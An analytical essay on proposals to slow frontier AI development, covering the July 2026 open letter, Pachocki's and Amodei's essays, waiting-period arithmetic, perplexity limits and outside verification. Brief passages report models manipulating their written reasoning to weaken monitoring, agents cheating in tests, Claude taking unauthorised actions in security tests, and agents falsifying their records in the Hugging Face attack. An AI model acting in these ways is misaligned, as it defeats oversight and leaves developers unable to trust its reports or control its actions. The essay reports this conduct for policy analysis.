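Other financial pressures remain, because a lower share price would make it harder to raise money for computing and would reduce the value of employees' shares. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which reduces how much they personally gain from a higher price. They still have an incentive to raise it, because they keep 20% and may want the rest to be worth as much as possible to the causes they support.

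The structure could have a measurable cost if investors pay less for shares with so little influence. The founders also benefit from it, since they can sell or give away most of their stock without losing control. The structure is therefore better evidence that they want the freedom to choose than that they will choose to wait. Mowshowitz reads the filing to mean that Anthropic will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. That reading suggests the company still considers waiting alone too expensive.

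### Two resignations

Employees can also put pressure on a company by refusing to work for it. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (September 2026) reported that researcher Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic. He warned that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. By early October, David Robinson, who had led the writing of safety reports at OpenAI, had left too, calling the company's culture "broken" (*OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns*, Digital Market Reports, October 2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

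Robinson's criticism deserves some weight because he saw closely, through his job, how OpenAI assessed its models. Neither resignation proves that a company released something it should have held back, and two departures are little evidence of what other employees think. But people who resign and issue warnings give up a job, which is a bigger sacrifice than a company makes by stating its own values.

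The companies lost two people, and public attention to AI risk surged after Coxon left. Whether these departures change the companies' decisions depends on how many others leave and how hard those people are to replace. If Amodei is right that competition for staff pushes companies to be more careful, resignations over safety should do the same. But they could also make a company less careful, because fewer worried employees would remain to argue for delaying the next release.

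## Slowing the growth of capability itself

In 2026, senior people at the leading companies began to argue for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of capability so that safety work can keep up. A developer that vets its customers controls who can use a model, but it can still build stronger ones as fast as it likes. Pacing applies even to models that never leave the company, and it is compatible with wide access because a company could build models more slowly and still offer every one to everyone.

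The argument for pacing depends on three claims:

- Capability is growing faster than developers' means of aligning and monitoring their models.
- Developers would use extra time to make their models safer.
- Slowing down would not hand the lead to someone less careful.

### The open letter and the essays

In July 2026, employees of several AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, a short statement saying that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). According to Clark, who signed it, the statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development. It does not ask any company to slow down now.

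By 28 July, 1,134 people had signed the letter, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Mowshowitz records in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that Anthropic also endorsed it as a company. Google DeepMind's position is less clear. Its chief strategy officer signed, and its head has suggested that no company could slow down without regulators' help, but neither commits Google to anything.

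OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, went further on 6 September, writing in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He wants companies to slow down voluntarily until there are shared safety standards for continued development, and says auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce them. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* noted that the essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

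Pachocki says he does not think greatly accelerating AI research is the right collective choice. OpenAI is still directing its research towards automating that work because he sees no other way for the company to remain at the frontier.

Later that month, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed placing outside evaluators inside every frontier company, then setting common safety standards and limits on speed among companies in democracies, and finally coordinating with authoritarian governments. His second essay, on 30 November, outlined a law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. The government could block training, internal use or public release.

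### Whether safety work is falling behind

Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps build its successors. OpenAI reported that its researchers were getting 3.1 days of machine work for every day they worked. But a day of machine work may be worth much less than a day of a researcher's work. According to Fortune (2026), more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and researchers delegated very little high-level planning.

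Some academics doubt that progress will speed up much. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he saw no real cause for concern and expected AI to simply continue progressing. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train". They are right that the amount of code a model writes is a poor measure of scientific progress. But the UK's AI Security Institute measured jumps in hacking ability without relying on the companies' accounts of their productivity.

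The evidence that safety work is falling behind comes largely from Pachocki's description of monitoring. OpenAI's main method is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. The company tries not to reward or punish that reasoning in training, so that the model has no direct incentive to hide a bad intention there. Pachocki gives three causes for the method's declining reliability:

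- Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, other AI systems and software tools, which developers often have to supervise.
- Models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning.
- Models can do more without writing any reasoning out.

Pachocki also says that Astra is significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, so alignment may have improved while OpenAI's ability to check it got worse. Progress in alignment and progress in capability have no common unit, so the claim that one is advancing faster than the other is a judgement. Pachocki's judgement is fairly credible because he is admitting a weakness in his own company's main safety method.

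### What developers would do with the time

Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet deceive people or act on their own well enough for researchers to study those dangers. He thinks current models provide plenty of evidence about what goes wrong. He argues that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it to improve alignment.

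*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic transferred more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance its models to safety projects. According to Fortune (2026), the company had already moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. These transfers are better evidence that Anthropic is prioritising safety than a general promise to do so, because they take people away from work that would make the next model more capable.

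Slowing capability could also slow some safety research. Pachocki points out that the two have often advanced together. For example, monitoring a model's reasoning became possible only after developers built models that reason in words. If the next important safety method needs a stronger model, a long pause would delay it.

This argument is stronger against a pause of many years than against a slowdown of several months. Researchers can already study why agents cheated in OpenAI's tests and why written reasoning is becoming less informative, because the models they have show both faults.

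A pause could also lead to a sudden leap in capability when it ended, if companies stopped training large models but kept buying chips and inventing better methods. To prevent this, the pause would have to limit research and computing as well as the largest training runs, which would make it much harder to enforce.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to

OpenAI promises in *An Alien Mind* to "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed". OpenAI had shown in August that it could pause some training, but the essay does not define when another pause would be necessary, leaving the company to decide.

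The new safety requirements that OpenAI mentioned in November could also slow its releases. Its 30-minute rule for severe alerts, introduced after the Hugging Face attack, shows how such a requirement can work. Because the rule is triggered by what a model does, it would not slow a company whose models were improving very quickly but had not set off an alert.

Anthropic paused some training after its models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the teams Anthropic reassigned had to meet security criteria before returning to their previous work. Such a pause lasts until the developer fixes the problem.

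On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had moved the start of pretraining for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Amodei said no specific incident had prompted the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). He made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, so the company was willing to accept at least a short delay on its own, even with new shareholders.

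Amodei also announced that Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research aimed at making future models more capable. During that time, the company can still test the model, sell it or use it for safety research.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Whose agreement it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators inside Anthropic | Work has begun | Anthropic's |
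| Six-week delay to Anthropic's next pretraining run | Under way | Anthropic's |
| 14-day wait before a new model helps to improve later ones | Adopted as an experiment | Anthropic's |
| OpenAI withholding further scaling "as needed" | Promised, with no stated trigger | OpenAI's |
| Wait of 60 to 90 days for every frontier developer | Proposed by Amodei | Legislators' |
| Shared limits on progress in pretraining | Proposed by Pachocki | Rival developers' or governments' |
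| International limits | Proposed by both | Governments', including China's |

### How much time a waiting period buys

A 14-day wait delays progress by less than 14 days, because researchers can carry on with the previous model. Suppose research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one. A wait of w days then costs this much research time:

days lost = w × (1 − 1/s)

Waiting 14 days to use a new model for research sets the work back about 4.7 days if the model makes research 1.5 times as fast, and seven days if it doubles the speed. The wait therefore causes a longer delay as models become more useful for research, which is also when a slowdown would be most valuable.

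Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, estimated the effect with a much more detailed model. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives median delays to two milestones:

| Waiting period | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
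| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland stresses that these medians come from wide ranges. The estimates for the longer period assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. If it covered only major releases, a company could avoid much of it by upgrading a model in small steps.

In Lifland's model, the six-week delay to pretraining pushes back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it sounds more substantial than the 14-day wait. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The effect is small because the delay happens once and other research continues in the meantime. The delay is therefore valuable mainly for the security and alignment work that Anthropic does during those weeks.

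The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström finds the 14 days so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a point at which nobody could stop it. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, which he calls optimistic, partly because it assumes no progress during the waits. If each new model made research 1.5 times as fast, the formula above would give 28 days.

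Even so, a short wait has some use as practice. Anthropic will have to decide which models count as advancing the frontier, separate capability research from other work, and keep a new model out of that research. A law requiring a 60- or 90-day wait would raise the same problems. Anthropic's staff were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. A 14-day wait could have covered at most a third of that period, while a 60-day wait beginning at the start of those six weeks would have continued past the announcement.

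### Measuring the pace with perplexity

A speed limit needs a measure of speed. In November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token in a test, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If a test has N tokens and the model gives the correct ones probabilities p₁ to p_N, then:

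log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A lower score means better prediction. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports that OpenAI measured its models on a set of its internal source code. The scores below appear in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The third column converts each score into the typical probability the model assigns to the correct token, assuming OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual.

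| Model or level | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% | |
| A later model | 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Further transformative capabilities |

These differences look small for such large changes in ability. Nobody could have worked out from the scores alone that a model at 0.76 would produce new mathematics, so a limit at 0.70 would not correspond to any known danger. It would slow general progress, which would be useful mainly because people cannot predict which abilities will come next.

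Perplexity would reflect some progress that a limit on computing power would not account for. Much of the recent acceleration may come from getting better results out of the same amount of computing, as a METR employee known online as Tenobrus observed. Perplexity would reflect those gains when they improve prediction.

However, perplexity measures only pretraining. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. During that time, its models learned to reason through problems at length and became much more capable. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's score would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

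Comparing companies' models is also difficult, because the companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data. They could reduce the first problem by measuring prediction per character. For the second, they would need a common test that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's private code could serve as that test only if OpenAI shared it or ran every rival's model on it. OpenAI acknowledges that its test set is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the apparent acceleration in 2026 is an artefact of measurement.

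The proposal put OpenAI at some disadvantage, because publishing the scores gave competitors useful information. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic and Google to publish their scores too. Anthropic prefers to track what models can do, but Mowshowitz complains that it has not named a specific alternative.

### Rivals and China

Anthropic acknowledged in June that a company that paused alone would mostly hand leadership to whoever continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-funded developers to agree on what starts it, what ends it and who oversees it.

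Such an agreement would be hard to reach even among American companies. Amodei notes that some coordination is legally difficult without government support, since competition law generally discourages rivals from agreeing to limit what they make. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported in the autumn that OpenAI's chief executive had explained to employees three proposals the industry was discussing, and predicted that getting every frontier developer to agree on one would be harder still.

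China is a larger obstacle to a long slowdown. Amodei believes the United States can take reasonable precautions without losing its lead, especially if it tightens export controls on advanced chips. But he hopes for an extra year or two, and a Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched Mythos 5 on cyber tasks about five months after Mythos 5 was released. If American companies delayed their next models by a year and Chinese developers did not slow down, the Americans could lose their lead in cyber capabilities.

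The true gap between American and Chinese models may be larger, because American companies have stronger models they have not released. Chinese developers may also progress more slowly if there are fewer new American models to learn from. These considerations make a slowdown of a few months fairly safe for the leaders, but not one of several years without an agreement with China.

Lifland thinks several years are necessary, because he doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing how to align an AI much more capable than people. He therefore thinks an international agreement is close to essential, and criticises Amodei for seeming to suggest that the risks could become very small without one. They disagree about China partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

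### Whether defence requires stronger AI

Pachocki's best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them for defence. Strong, aligned AI could secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections, perhaps against engineered pathogens. A developer that slows down might therefore leave everyone exposed to a more reckless developer's model.

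Part of this argument is sound. Landolt and colleagues found that defenders need a better model than attackers just to keep up, so if a dangerous model is about to become widely available, defenders would benefit from having a stronger one first.

But in cybersecurity, defenders already have too few people to act on what existing models find, as the backlog of unpatched open-source flaws shows. A stronger model would find still more. Pachocki himself calls for using the best available models to secure critical systems during what he sees as a narrow window, and developers can do that without training the next generation at full speed.

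The defender must also be able to trust the model. An agent that protects a power grid needs extensive access to it, so a misaligned one could do great damage. Pachocki says developers have not solved alignment or monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed, and this weakens the case for building stronger defensive agents quickly. He accepts that the need for defence must not become "an excuse for recklessness". His argument supports keeping careful developers somewhat ahead of careless ones, which may require much less than maximum speed.

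### What slowing down would cost

Slower progress could delay treatments for people who are already ill. Amodei favours slowing down but also stresses this drawback. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

Suppose AI will eventually lead to treatments that save 10 million lives a year. A slowdown that delayed them all by one year would result in 10 million more deaths. The world has about 8 billion people, so the slowdown would have to reduce the chance of human extinction by about one in 800, or 0.125 percentage points, to save as many lives on average.

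People who think a year of extra safety work would reduce the risk of extinction from AI by a whole percentage point should accept the delay, while those who consider such extinction practically impossible should reject it unless the slowdown also prevents smaller disasters. The calculation leaves out future generations, and including them would strengthen the case for waiting. It probably also overstates the harm from delay, because doctors and scientists could keep using existing models and clinical trials would take time anyway.

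Many supporters of pacing want those benefits too. Mowshowitz argues in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that most people who signed the July letter want AI to advance at least as fast as the letter's opponents want it to, and mainly want to avoid an extreme acceleration. If he is right, a limit on only the fastest self-improvement would sacrifice much less than an immediate pause.

Critics also suspect that leading companies want to protect their position. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, Reece (2026) remarks that a pause by competitors would be convenient for a company that would keep earning revenue. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) points out that Anthropic called for a slowdown in June, days after it had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares.

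O'Callahan (2026), a programmer who signed the letter, replies in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that everyone he knows among the signatories is sincere. They may well be, but a sincere proposal can still entrench the companies that make it. Whether it does depends on the rule. If every developer had to stop training, the current leaders would keep their customers while smaller rivals lost the chance to catch up. Amodei's waiting period would apply to models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would fall mostly on the leaders. Requirements for audits and risk assessments could still favour large companies if they also applied to developers far behind the frontier.

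### The case for stopping first

Lifland would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. He thinks a pause would show China that the United States was serious. If negotiations failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but only as fast as necessary to avoid losing.

This plan accounts for the Chinese threat better than a simple demand to stop, because it includes a way to restart. Its weakness is that Chinese leaders might see a pause as a chance to catch up rather than as evidence of good faith, and the United States would learn which only after giving up some of its lead. A short pause with a public deadline would limit that loss but put less pressure on negotiators to reach a lasting agreement.

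Häggström supports SURA, or "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". He argues that a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay that outcome. But one company's withdrawal might delay it very little, given that OpenAI matched Mythos Preview's hacking ability within weeks, so most of the benefit would have to come from raising awareness. If a leading company gave up billions of dollars because it considered its own product too dangerous, governments would find that harder to dismiss than an essay. They might still do nothing, and the company could not easily regain its position.

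In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that federal law should let states pass stricter rules and that companies should remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness. He also accepts that safeguards solve most of the practical problems of today's systems, but he considers even the best current safety practices badly inadequate for much more capable systems. He therefore thinks Anthropic's race to set an example on safety is not worthwhile if it also encourages others to race towards those systems.

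### What would bind a company, and who could check

None of the voluntary measures is binding, because the company that adopted each one can lift it alone. Anthropic can end its 14-day experiment, and OpenAI decides when withholding a model is "needed". Williams and Freund explain that Anthropic's scaling policy also allows the company to proceed while reporting that it considers the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high.

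A law could bind companies if it set the trigger in advance and gave an agency power to enforce it. Amodei proposes letting the government stop companies from training or deploying models that cross capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Lifland supports that power but expects endless disputes over whether a model is safe enough. He prefers capping the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Early in December, California's attorney general and a state senator announced a bill to impose "speed limits" on AI, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

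Each kind of limit would leave a different gap:

| Limit | What an outsider would have to check | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Which models researchers used, when and for what | Progress made with older models |
| Cap on computing for AI research | How many chips ran research, and for how long | More efficient methods |
| Limit on perplexity | Scores on a shared, secret test | Improvements after pretraining |
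| Capability threshold | Test results and evidence about safeguards | Abilities that the tests fail to reveal |

Nobody outside the company can make these checks, so Amodei calls for embedded evaluators. They could confirm, for example, that nobody had used a new model for capability research during its first 14 days. He compares them to the supervisors whom some regulators place inside banks. Unlike bank supervisors, however, the evaluators have no legal authority. Anthropic invited them and could ask them to leave, though outsiders would at least be able to see that they had left if the company had announced the arrangement in advance.

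Outside reviewers have already reached conclusions that companies would not welcome. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* used non-public material to examine Anthropic's claim that its models posed very low catastrophic risk from automating research, and found that the company's report did not adequately support the claim. METR also says that, during a three-week test, one of its employees and a Redwood Research employee found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's system for detecting misaligned behaviour. These reviews show that access can expose weak evidence and faulty safeguards, but they did not give the reviewers power to stop anything.

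The purpose of the work would be the hardest thing to verify during a waiting period. An evaluator could see from computer logs that a new model had edited some training software, but the same edit might both prevent a security failure and make the next model cheaper to train. A rule barring the new model from all training software during the wait could avoid disputes over purpose, but it would delay some safety work. The logs would also need protection from the models themselves, since agents in the Hugging Face attack had learned to falsify parts of their records.
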